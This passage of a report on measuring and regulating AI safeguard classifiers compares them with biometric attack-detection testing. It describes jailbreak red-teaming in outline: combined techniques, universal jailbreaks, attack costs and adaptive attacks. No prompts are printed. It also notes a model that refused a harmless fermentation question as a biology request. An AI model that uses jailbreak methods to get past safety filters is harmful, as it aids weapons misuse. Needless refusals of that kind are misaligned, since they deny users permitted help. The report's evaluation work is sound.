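Safeguards also change much faster than police search software. Police upgraded their search algorithm in 2021 and were still using Cognitec's software at the end of 2025, so even a slow test described software that was still in use. Anthropic had a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 within a month of launch, relaxed the biology rules in August and had reached Fable 5.2 by November. If a tester had taken 21 months to publish results for the original system, the results would have been out of date long before they appeared.

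A safeguard classifier's error rates can change even if the developer doesn't change the classifier. Anthropic's linear probe reads Claude's activations, so if the company retrains Claude, the probe's old weights and threshold may no longer separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The developer then has to fit a new probe. A classifier that reads only text is more robust, but a new main model writes different answers, some of which may be easier or harder to judge. Testers therefore have to name the main model as well as the classifier when they report a result.

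Safeguards can also vary between customers. Police forces search one national database, whereas Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos without Fable's full set of safeguards. This is a sensible way to serve biologists and security testers, but a regulator that tests only an ordinary account learns nothing about the filters on other accounts. The regulator needs to know which settings are in use, how many customers have each one and what conditions they must meet to get it.

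Safeguards are easier to regulate than face recognition in one respect. Each developer controls its filters centrally and can log every change automatically, whereas a face recognition inspector has to find out what dozens of police forces do with their results.

### Keeping a test result up to date

The simplest remedy is a version identifier. The developer gives every combination of main model, classifier, written rules and thresholds its own label, and the tester prints the label next to the error rates. To stop a developer from changing the system and keeping the label, the label can include a cryptographic hash, which is a short string a program computes from the files. Changing a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the string completely. Outsiders can't reconstruct the files from the string, although a threshold hashed by itself needs a secret random number added first, because otherwise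 anyone could hash every likely value until one matched. An inspector who later obtains the files can check that they produce the published string.

The label shows that something has changed, but not whether the filter got better or worse. Unless a secure enclave is used to prove that the developer computed the label from the running system, the regulator has to trust the developer on this until an inspection.

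The regulator learns more from notice of a threshold change. If the tester has already run the filter and kept the score of every prompt, it can recalculate both error rates for a new threshold within minutes. Similarly, anyone who knew the police's threshold could read the rates for each group from the table for the police database. If the police had been required to report both changes in 2024, the ICO could have asked for the laboratory's draft and seen immediately how the reversal affected those rates.

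Developers will object that having to give notice delays urgent fixes and helps attackers. The rule could let them tighten a filter immediately and report the change within a few days, but require notice before they loosen one. The regulator can keep the notices confidential so that attackers don't learn when a filter has become more lenient. Changes that make a filter stricter on some requests and more lenient on others, as rewriting its rules usually does, are harder to handle. The developer would have to estimate how such a change affects both error rates and report the estimates.

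Notice is not enough when the developer has retrained the classifier or replaced the main model, because the stored scores came from the old system. Such changes should trigger a new test, as should a new setting for a large group of customers. Small changes need a trigger too, because they add up. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful prompts, and the developer makes ten adjustments, each of which raises the miss rate by a twentieth of its current value. No single adjustment looks important, but together they raise the miss rate to about 8%. The regulator should therefore compare each new version with the last independently tested version, rather than with the version just before it.

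Every retest on the developer's servers exposes the hidden prompts again. If developers release new versions every month or two, an evaluator can't realistically write thousands of new prompts each time. As a compromise, the developer could rerun a standard set of prompts after every change and send the results to the regulator. The independent tester would then use its hidden prompts only for large changes and occasional checks.

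Unlike these remedies, unannounced test prompts don't depend on the developer to report what it has done. The tester opens ordinary accounts and sends harmful prompts to the live service at random times, mixed with everyday questions. This tests the version and threshold that customers get, including any faults the developer hasn't noticed.

A tester can detect a serious change with a modest number of prompts. Suppose a filter catches 95% of one kind of prompt, and the tester sends 200 of them a month. The tester expects about ten misses and raises an alarm at 17 or more. If the filter has not changed and the misses are independent, chance alone will trigger the alarm in about one month in 40. If the catch rate has fallen to 90%, the tester would raise it in about four months out of five. Changes in the false positive rate are much harder to detect. At a rate of 0.1%, the tester would expect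 only one false flag per 1,000 harmless prompts, so it would be better to inspect the developer's records of flagged traffic.

A tester who doesn't know whether the classifier or the main model refused a prompt can still notice an increase in harmful answers, and then ask the developer for the classifier's scores. Developers also close accounts that are repeatedly used to ask about weapons, which would interrupt the testing. The regulator could get each developer to agree in advance to tolerate a certain number of test accounts without knowing which they are, and to reopen any it closes by mistake. The tester should also replace the accounts regularly, because a developer that recognized them could apply a stricter filter to them than to other accounts. To test the settings that only vetted customers receive, the tester would need vetted accounts, which would be hard to open secretly because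 the developer checks who its customers are. The developer would have to let the regulator send prompts through some real customers' accounts, with those customers' consent.

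## Testing against people who try to defeat the system

A tester can find out whether a filter has changed by sending the same kinds of harmful prompt every month. This reveals little about security, because a person who wants forbidden help will usually rewrite a refused request and try again. Biometric testers learned to run a separate test for attackers who adapt.

### Impostors who make no effort

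NIST measures a matcher's false match rate by comparing photographs of different people in the same collection, none of whom was trying to look like anyone else. Testers call this a zero-effort impostor attempt. The change log in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) shows that the editors replaced "active impostor attempt" with this term in April 2017 and added separate test procedures for real attacks a month later.

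The two tests need different software as well as different data. A matcher that mistakes one person for another once in a million comparisons may still unlock a phone for anyone who holds up a picture of the owner, because the picture shows the right face. Making the matcher more accurate doesn't help, so the system needs a second program that judges whether a live person is in front of the camera.

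A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a biometric sensor, for example with a mask or a false fingerprint. The attacker may want to pass as a particular person, which testers call impersonation, or to avoid being recognised, which they call evasion. A jailbreak is more like evasion, since the attacker wants the classifier to mistake a harmful request for a harmless one. A safeguard test that uses only plainly worded harmful requests is equivalent to the zero-effort test.

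### Why the worst family counts

The international standard for testing attack detection is ISO/IEC 30107-3, which ISO (2023) last revised in January 2023. Tolosana, Gomez-Barrero and colleagues (2019), in *Biometric Presentation Attack Detection*, quote its main definitions. The standard sorts attacks into "species", or attack families, that share a production method, such as silicone masks. It then defines two error rates:

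$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks of one family that the system accepts as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of that family in the test}}$$

$$\text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{honest attempts that the system rejects as attacks}}{\text{all honest attempts in the test}}$$

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. For a safeguard, APCER would be the false negative rate for one family of jailbreaks and BPCER the false positive rate. A system has one BPCER but a separate APCER for each family, and testers report the highest APCER among families that take similar effort. Testers used to average the two rates into a single score, but Tolosana and colleagues note that the standard now deprecates this.

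An invented test of two face products shows why the highest rate matters:

| Attack family | Attempts | Missed by product A | Missed by product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 80 (8%) |
| Video on a tablet | 900 | 18 (2%) | 81 (9%) |
| Silicone mask | 100 | 45 (45%) | 10 (10%) |
| All attempts together | 2,000 | 73 (3.7%) | 171 (8.6%) |
| Worst family | | 45% | 10% |

A looks more than twice as good as B on the overall figures, but only because the tester used few masks. Someone with a mask would get past A after two or three attempts on average, and B after about ten.

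Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, put this reasoning into a formula. An attacker who knows the odds picks the attack with the highest payoff,

$$u = r(1-p) - c_f\,p - c$$

where $r$ is the reward for success, $p$ the chance of detection, $c_f$ the cost of getting caught and $c$ the cost of the attack. Suppose that a mask costs $300 and a printed photo $1, and that failure costs nothing. Against product A, a thief after a bank account with $2,000 in it can expect to gain $600 with the mask and $19 with the photo. If the account holds only $500, the mask loses $75 on average and the photo gains $4, so the thief uses the photo.

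The attack family that matters is therefore the one the system detects least often among attacks that are worth their cost to the attacker. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar simplify by treating every attack within the attacker's budget as free, so the attacker's best choice is always the least-detected attack.

### Levels that cap the attacker's time and money

The test laboratory iBeta turns this idea into certification levels, which are part of its own programme and not part of the ISO standard. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* calls confusing the levels with the standard the most repeated mistake in the industry and says it appears even in tenders.

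iBeta (2022) describes Level 1 testing as using basic attacks that a layman could manage. At Level 2, testers act as attackers with more knowledge and specialised materials. Each level limits the resources they may use on each attack family. According to *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards*, a guide by the vendor Unidata, Level 2 testers get two to four days and up to $300 per family. A product passes if it misses at most 1% of attacks and rejects at most 15% of honest users. Level 3, which iBeta introduced later, allows custom-made masks. According to Unidata, its testers get up to seven days per family, with no fixed cost limit.

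A buyer can understand the limited claim in a certificate of this kind, that the product withstood people with a stated amount of time and money. The claim is less precise than it looks. Testers make about 150 attempts per family, and by the rule of 3 a product that stops all 150 could still miss 2%. Companies also get two retries after failing the readiness review and one after failing the test itself, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, and a buyer who sees the final certificate probably won't know how many they used.

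The 15% allowance would be too high for a safeguard. A person whose selfie is rejected can take another, but a chatbot that refused about one in seven harmless questions would lose customers.

### NIST's test of nine attack families

NIST tested attack detection in early 2023, again with hidden images and free entry. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 algorithms from 45 developers, on about 20,000 pictures of attacks and 21,000 of honest users. All the algorithms looked for impersonation, and 27 also looked for evasion. For one of its two main measures, NIST set each algorithm's threshold to reject 1% of the pictures of honest users, then counted the attacks the algorithm missed in each family of attacks.

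The table gives those miss rates for impersonation. One column shows the best result any algorithm achieved in each family, and the other shows the results of a single algorithm from ID R&D, a US developer.

| Attack family | Best result by any algorithm | ID R&D's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a tablet | 0% | 0% |
| The same, in close-up | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 2% |
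| Type 7 (not named) | 1.2% | 42% |
| Type 1 (not named) | 7% | 10% |
| Type 4 (not named) | 13% | 42% |

ID R&D's algorithm was among the best at detecting photographs but let through two in five attacks from two other families of attack. No algorithm was the best in every family. Evasion was harder to detect, and in one family even the best algorithm missed 62% of the attacks.

Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concluded from the results that the best software gives businesses reason to be confident of catching most spoof attempts. That conclusion is fair for photographs, which are probably what most fraudsters try first, but a fraudster who knew about type 4 would have no reason to use a photograph.

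Adding up the scores of four good algorithms worked better than using the best one alone in every impersonation category. The algorithms evidently miss different attacks, much as Anthropic's probe and its second classifier make different mistakes.

NIST also had to decide how much to tell attackers. It had planned to name none of the attack families, partly to stop developers from tuning their software to particular attacks. After seeing the results, it named only the families that several developers detect well and published the error rates for the rest under numbers instead of names. It gave developers report cards on their own algorithms. A safeguard tester could do the same, so that the public learns that a filter has a serious weakness without learning what it is.

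### FAR.AI's test of four models

There is not yet an agreed way to judge or compare AI safeguards, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI. The closest thing to NIST's attack test is a leaderboard that FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, launched in July 2026. It covers Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

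In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 requests that a model should refuse, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker put together another 500.

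Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 others, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72. The team ran several hundred thousand prompts in all, according to the launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

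| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per universal jailbreak found at random | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of finding one, by domain (biology excluded) | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

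More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model, so a determined attacker could presumably do better.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, attributed this to developers working on biology first and to the line between permitted and forbidden help being clearer there than in chemistry. An average over the five domains would not show the biology result.

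In its launch post, FAR.AI describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report more carefully describes $58 as the average cost of a jailbreak that worked in at least one domain.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. An automated judge, built on a small OpenAI model, decided whether each answer gave real help. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, it wrongly reported a success in 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, and FAR.AI would not have counted it. The zeros for Fable and Sol look more reliable. When people checked 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, they found no successful jailbreaks, so the judge had missed none there.

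### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI's launch post quotes costs from $24, for cyberattacks on Grok, to more than $14,000. These figures come from two different calculations. The $24, like the $58, is what the team spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so a dozen near-copies of one idea make a model look a dozen times cheaper to break. The range of $102 to $581 comes from a model of an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops on finding it. Roughly,

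$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per prompt} \times \text{prompts per combination} \times \text{combinations tried}$$

Suppose a prompt costs 5 cents, the attacker needs 12 prompts on average to judge a combination, and one combination in 50 works. The expected cost of finding a working combination is then $0.05 × 12 × 50, or $30. Timm and colleagues also raise the cost estimate when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another.

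The $14,200 figure is a lower bound. By the rule of 3, if none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to 0.3% of all combinations may still work, which is 300,000 out of 100 million. Finding one would cost $14,200 if the share were that high. The technical report therefore gives the same figure wherever the random search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many combinations without success, the bound would have been about ten times higher, even though the models would have been no stronger.

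The ranking depends less on the assumptions than the prices do. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions one at a time, Grok always came out cheapest and Gemini next. But an attacker who skipped the quick first stage would pay about $925 for Grok in the median domain instead of $164, and $3,300 for Gemini instead of $393. These costs include only the fees for running the models, not the attacker's time, the work of building FAR.AI's tools, or the accounts that a developer might close along the way.

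In Khodabakhsh and Akhtar's formula, the cost of an attack matters only in relation to the attacker's reward. A cost of $14,000 would put off a curious teenager, but hardly a criminal group that expects to collect millions in ransom.

### The Minimal Standard and its limits

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. It requires a developer to use reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds reliably gets working help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Each defence it requires is publicly described, and several developers already use it.

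A failure under this standard is more informative than a pass. If a model fails, someone with public techniques and a few hundred dollars can break it, and its developer could have prevented this by copying its competitors. A pass shows only that the model withstood these attacks, and it might not withstand others. FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

The test's most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker watches how the model responds and adjusts. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running them on every request would have been too expensive, although they consider these attacks particularly effective against the best-defended models. Gleave said a determined expert can break the strongest models within weeks. FAR.AI also left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Gleave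 said his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

The team also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Jailbreaks can make a model less competent. One study that Gleave cited found that they cut accuracy by up to 92%, but more recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in new models. It would therefore be unwise to rely on jailbroken models being too inaccurate to cause harm.

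To a biometric tester, the most obvious gap is that FAR.AI reports nothing like BPCER. A model that refused every question about chemistry would do very well on the leaderboard. Such caution may explain some of Fable's score, since Gleave mentioned that it treated his question about how sake ferments as a biology request and passed him to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on December 1, that counts both answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones, including under common attacks, but combines the two in one number.

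FAR.AI is independent of the four developers in that it chose the attacks and published the results. But it also tests models for developers before release, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses.

As of early December 2026, FAR.AI does not appear to have published a second edition, and none of the four developers appears to have replied in public. According to Gleave, they react very differently in private. One treats a severe universal jailbreak as its highest priority, while another says that fixing one isn't on the roadmap. A common scale of severity might make their responses more consistent. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum,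 an industry body, proposed such a scale in November. The scale would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

### Why jailbreaks outrun a list of attacks

ISO's method works best when the list of attack families grows slowly, as it did for fingerprints. The public collections that Tolosana and colleagues review used eight materials for false fingers up to 2013 and eleven up to 2015, and their own collection used 35. A new kind of mask takes materials and days of work, and its maker has to make another for each victim. But an attacker can rewrite a prompt in seconds, and once someone posts a working jailbreak online, anyone can copy it for free.

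Even a slowly growing list of attacks is a problem, because detectors do worse on attacks they weren't trained on. Tolosana and colleagues cite a fingerprint study in which error rates were six times higher for unfamiliar materials. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar suggest estimating this weakness by leaving each known family of attacks out of training in turn and taking the worst result. Fomin left out datasets of prompts in the same way. An outside tester can't retrain a developer's classifier, but the developer could run this test itself and report the result.

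A hidden set of jailbreaks therefore goes out of date even if it never leaks. NIST likewise wants AI security tests in general to keep changing, because real attackers tailor their techniques to each target. Scores can move quickly. On the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, kept by the security company F5, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 lost between 11 and 18 points out of 100 from one edition to the next. A published model doesn't change by itself, so the drop presumably came from new attacks or new scoring.

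Levels are also less useful for jailbreaks, because publication can lower them. A lifelike silicone mask is still expensive to make after everyone knows how, so it remains a Level 3 attack. A jailbreak that took an expert three weeks to find becomes a Level 1 attack the day it appears on a forum, and stays one until the developer blocks it. A certificate for a safeguard would therefore need a date, and the developer would have to keep watching for published attacks. The developer can't rely on researchers to publish what they find, because some are bound by secrecy agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

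Attack families are also harder to define for safeguard classifiers. A mask is either silicone or not, but most of FAR.AI's attacks combine several techniques and so belong to several families. A tester can still report a miss rate for each technique and for common combinations. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* recommends that developers publish success rates by attack family with every new model, which is close to what ISO requires. When a tester compares many families, as with many languages, chance tends to make the worst one look worse than it is, so the tester should retest that family with new attacks before publishing its miss rate.

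Defence can still work. An attacker can change a prompt in seconds, but the new version usually fails too. All 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations failed as universal jailbreaks against Fable and Sol. Gleave spent most of a decade believing that nobody would solve this kind of problem, but now thinks that defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs long, detailed help. Such an attacker has to get thousands of words of help from the model without triggering any monitor.

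### Fixed attacks, a price or a budget

A tester can measure resistance to jailbreaks in three ways, and each supports a different claim.

| Method | What a good result means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | The system stops these attacks | Goes out of date as attackers find new ones |
| Estimated cost to break | This way of searching costs at least so much | Depends on the tester's tools; gives only a bound for strong systems |
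| Experts with a stated budget | People with this skill, time and access failed | Expensive, and another team might succeed |

A fixed set of attacks is the cheapest to repeat and the fairest for comparing developers, because every system faces the same attacks. It also shows whether a new version of a system has become weaker. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a benchmark of this type. Its main measure is the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety with and without attacks. But a model that gives harmful help half the time, with or without attacks, would have a gap of zero.

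Testers can slow the ageing by adding new attacks regularly. The security company Gray Swan collects attacks for its private tests from public contests it runs. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. Such a number is easier to interpret than a dollar figure, but one lucky answer is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

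An estimated cost of attack is most useful for weak systems. The estimates showed that almost any attacker could defeat Grok and Gemini, and they distinguished between the two. Fable and Sol had the same bound, so the estimates could not show which was stronger.

To learn about strong systems, a tester needs experts who adapt, and their results can also be quantified. Suppose that several teams attack a system for $H$ hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, and that people like them find such jailbreaks at a steady rate. By the rule of 3, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/H$ per hour. If $H$ is 1,000, this means that finding a jailbreak takes more than about 330 hours on average. The 3,000 hours of attacks on Anthropic's early prototype would raise that lower bound to 1,000 hours, but only for people like those who took part. A few much better attackers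 could need far less time, so the tester should describe who the experts were and what they had done before.

The testers should also have the access that a serious attacker might get. The report should state how many accounts they used, how much they spent on prompts, whether they could see the classifier's scores, and whether the developer blocked them during the test.

Biometric evaluators already combine a fixed test set with attacks they devise freely. A related standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO, 2020), sets minimum test sizes and maximum error rates for one part of an evaluation. In another part, the evaluator tries variations on the attacks to find one that works and rates the weakness by how much effort it took. For a safeguard, the experts could start from the attack family it handled worst in the fixed set. They would have to return at least once or twice a year, even if the developer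 had changed nothing, because attackers will have changed their methods.

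## What a regulator can do with a test result

A tester can publish a filter's error rates and report how long experts attacked it, but it can't make the developer act on the results. That takes legal power or a large budget. US authorities have used biometric tests in four ways, one of which has since lapsed:

| Use | Example | What the authority required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
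| Checking claims | Federal case against the vendor IntelliVision | Reliable testing behind any claim about accuracy | Order final since January 2025 |
| Choosing what to buy | Fingerprint software for federal identity cards | A pass in NIST's MINEX test | In use |
| Setting a legal minimum | Face recognition for police in Virginia | 98% true positives in a NIST report | Expired on July 1, 2026 |
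| Compelling access | Face recognition for public agencies in Washington State | An interface for independent tests | In force |

### Checking what a vendor claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against deceptive business practices. IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face recognition software used in home security systems. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, lists claims the company had made since late 2018. IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias", training on millions of faces and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It also promised that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video.

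IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST's public results contradicted some of the company's claims. Error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and in December 2023 none of the company's algorithms was among the 100 best on false non-match rate. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained its software on images of only about 100,000 people, plus variants it generated from those images, and that it had not tested enough to support its claim about spoofing. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

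The ranking was less damning than it sounds because it covered only one error rate in NIST's verification test. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that a 2022 algorithm from the company ranked 74th in one category of the identification test and 95th in another. Neither rank justifies "one of the highest". However, the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) omits the fact that the ranking covered one error rate, and says only that the software was not among the top hundred that NIST had tested.

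The FTC made the settlement final on January 14, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported. Under the FTC's order, the company may not make any claim about accuracy, bias or spoofing unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support it. Qualified people must do the testing objectively, by a method that experts generally accept. The company must record the method, the results, how many images and people the test used, and where they came from. It must also keep any information that contradicts the results, which makes it harder to run several tests and keep only the best result. FTC staff may pose as customers to check compliance. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $51,744, the FTC said when it announced the case.

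The order sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require an outside tester, so IntelliVision's own staff could do the testing. It also relies on experts agreeing about how to test, which they largely do for face recognition but don't yet do for safeguards. If a regulator copied this wording into an order about a safeguard classifier, the developer could argue that almost any test met it, and a critic could argue that none did. An order about safeguards would therefore have to specify the measurements.

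Ferguson's statement is the most useful of these documents for judging vague claims. He supported the charge about bias but declined to define the word, because he thought its meaning was open to philosophical and political dispute. IntelliVision had not defined it either, so he thought the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates for all groups. By the same reasoning, a developer that calls its safeguards "more effective" would need evidence both that they miss fewer harmful requests and that they take longer to break, since a reasonable customer could understand the phrase either way.

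Policing claims has two weaknesses as a way to improve safeguards. First, a company that makes no claims about its product has none to substantiate. Second, NIST's ranking could count against IntelliVision only because the company had volunteered for the test. If it hadn't, the FTC could still have charged it with making unsupported claims, but with less evidence that they were false. If testing stays voluntary and regulators use the results to challenge advertisements, cautious companies will have another reason not to enter.

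State authorities are already applying consumer protection law to AI safeguards. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies over sexualized images that people had made with the chatbot Grok. Virginia alleges that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards and seeks up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). It also alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users. SpaceXSI, the subsidiary that runs Grok, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). No court has ruled on these claims. Dated error rates from an outside tester, measured before and after the reported changes, would help a court decide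 between the two accounts.

The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). It is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and plans to request information from the companies and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC has not said which conduct it is examining.

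A change in policy can lead the FTC to cancel an order of this kind. IntelliVision's is meant to last 20 years, but in a July 2025 plan the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel those that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, after deciding that the facts alleged had never amounted to a violation (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*). The FTC's case page for IntelliVision still describes that order as final.

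### Making a test a condition of purchase

US federal employees and contractors carry identity cards that store data from two of their fingerprints. One agency may issue a card and another may read it with software from a different company. A vendor's software is therefore useless to the government if it is accurate only with its own data. NIST's MINEX test checks whether the software works with other vendors' data, and vendors must pass it before agencies can use their software for the cards.

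The pass mark limits both error rates, so a vendor can't pass by making its matcher more lenient. Under the 2007 edition of NIST's specification for the cards, software that encodes fingerprints had to work with every approved matcher. When set to accept 1% of impostors, the matcher could miss at most 1% of true matches. A false match rate of 1% is far too high for a national database but more tolerable when the person also has to present a card.

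A government that buys AI models could likewise refuse to buy from a developer without a published safeguard test. This would need no new law on what developers may sell to others, and a large contract may persuade a company that would ignore a ranking. But a purchaser mostly cares about its own use. A federal biology laboratory wants a filter that rarely interrupts its scientists, and would probably buy the version for vetted customers, which has weaker filters. The contract would have to require a test of the version everyone else gets in order to protect the public. Purchasing rules also wouldn't influence a developer that doesn't want government customers.

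### Virginia's 98 percent

In 2022 Virginia became the first US state to require a NIST evaluation of the face recognition its police use, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The law covered state, local and campus police. The campus police provision, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* in the Code of Virginia, required an algorithm to have shown "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant datasets in a NIST report. It also required "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups but did not define "minimal".

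A true positive rate of 98% means the algorithm misses 2% of true matches. The rule did not mention false positives or a threshold, so a program that declared every pair of faces a match would meet it.

A rule that sets only a minimum true-positive rate can favour the worse setting, as the UK test of the police database software shows. At a threshold of 0.85, the software found 97.4% of true matches and returned a wrong person in 0.2% of searches for people who were not in the database. At 0.70, it found 99.8% of true matches but returned a wrong person in 32.6% of those searches. Only the 0.70 setting would meet a minimum of 98% true positives.

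Virginia's purchasing office had to turn the law into a list of approved products. Its *DPS Directive* (2025) required algorithms to reach 98% on five datasets in NIST's verification test or three in its identification test, up from the one dataset required by the law. NIST's verification figures already assume a low false match rate, so in that test the 98% requirement included an implicit limit on false matches. But police mostly search databases, and an algorithm could get on the list without reaching 98% in any test of searching.

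For identification, the directive gives the basis of approval as "R=1, T=0". In NIST's notation, this means the right person came first in the list of candidates, with no score threshold. The false positive rate is then 100% for anyone who isn't in the database. A true positive rate measured this way can suit an investigator who examines every candidate, but it doesn't measure how often the software will suggest an innocent person.

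The directive gives no number for differences between groups either. Its list includes algorithms from Innovatrics and Corsight. Other NIST results showed large differences in false matches for software from both vendors, though not necessarily for the listed versions. *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, had already included the accuracy rule among the features of the bill that could harm people of color.

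We can't tell whether the minimum improved police searches, because hardly any departments used face recognition. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services found in *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) that no department reported using it in 2023 or 2024. In a follow-up survey, three of 154 departments said that they had used it. Two had withheld the information to protect investigations, and one hadn't known that it had to report. Most of the others said that they hadn't used the technology because they lacked money or staff, or that they had never considered it. Only a handful gave the state's policy and reporting rules as a reason.

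The law's provisions expired on July 1, 2026. The Code now forbids campus police from buying or deploying face recognition unless another statute expressly allows it.

### When a test looks like approval

NIST makes vendors state that a result is not an endorsement. Virginia's directive carries a similar notice, but prints it directly above a list headed "Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms", so a police chief could understandably read the heading and miss the notice.

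Other Virginia documents made the test sound stronger than it was. The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, which trains prosecutors and police, describes the requirement as 98% true positives "across all demographic groups". But the statute required 98% on a dataset as a whole, which an algorithm can reach while doing much worse for a small group.

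The Department of Criminal Justice Services wrote that NIST had periodically conducted the State Police's "quality assurance testing". NIST had tested a vendor's algorithms on NIST's own photographs, but had not examined the State Police's cameras, database, threshold or staff. The vendor also updated the algorithm automatically during routine maintenance, so the version in use could change without the police choosing it. The purchasing office told departments to confirm with the vendor that they were using the listed version. This was sensible advice, but departments still had to rely on the vendor's word.

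An advertisement for the vendor FaceTec on the trade site ID Tech goes further, offering "NIST/iBeta Certified Liveness Detection". The phrase may refer to NIST's accreditation programme, which has assessed iBeta. Accreditation concerns the laboratory's competence, and NIST does not certify the products that the laboratory tests.

The same thing could easily happen with safeguards. A company could truthfully advertise a filter as "Tested by CAISI" even if the filter did badly. A regulator can reduce the problem by banning the tester's name from advertisements unless the error rates and the version tested appear next to it. Readers may still skip the numbers, but a company with high error rates would be less keen to mention the test.

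### Making vendors open their products to testers

The Revised Code of Washington's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020) requires a public agency that deploys face recognition to make the vendor provide an interface through which outsiders can run "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" for accuracy and unfair differences between groups. If the tests reveal a material difference between groups, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce it. The law doesn't set a minimum test result. Counsel Stack's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2026) reproduces the section as part of the current code.

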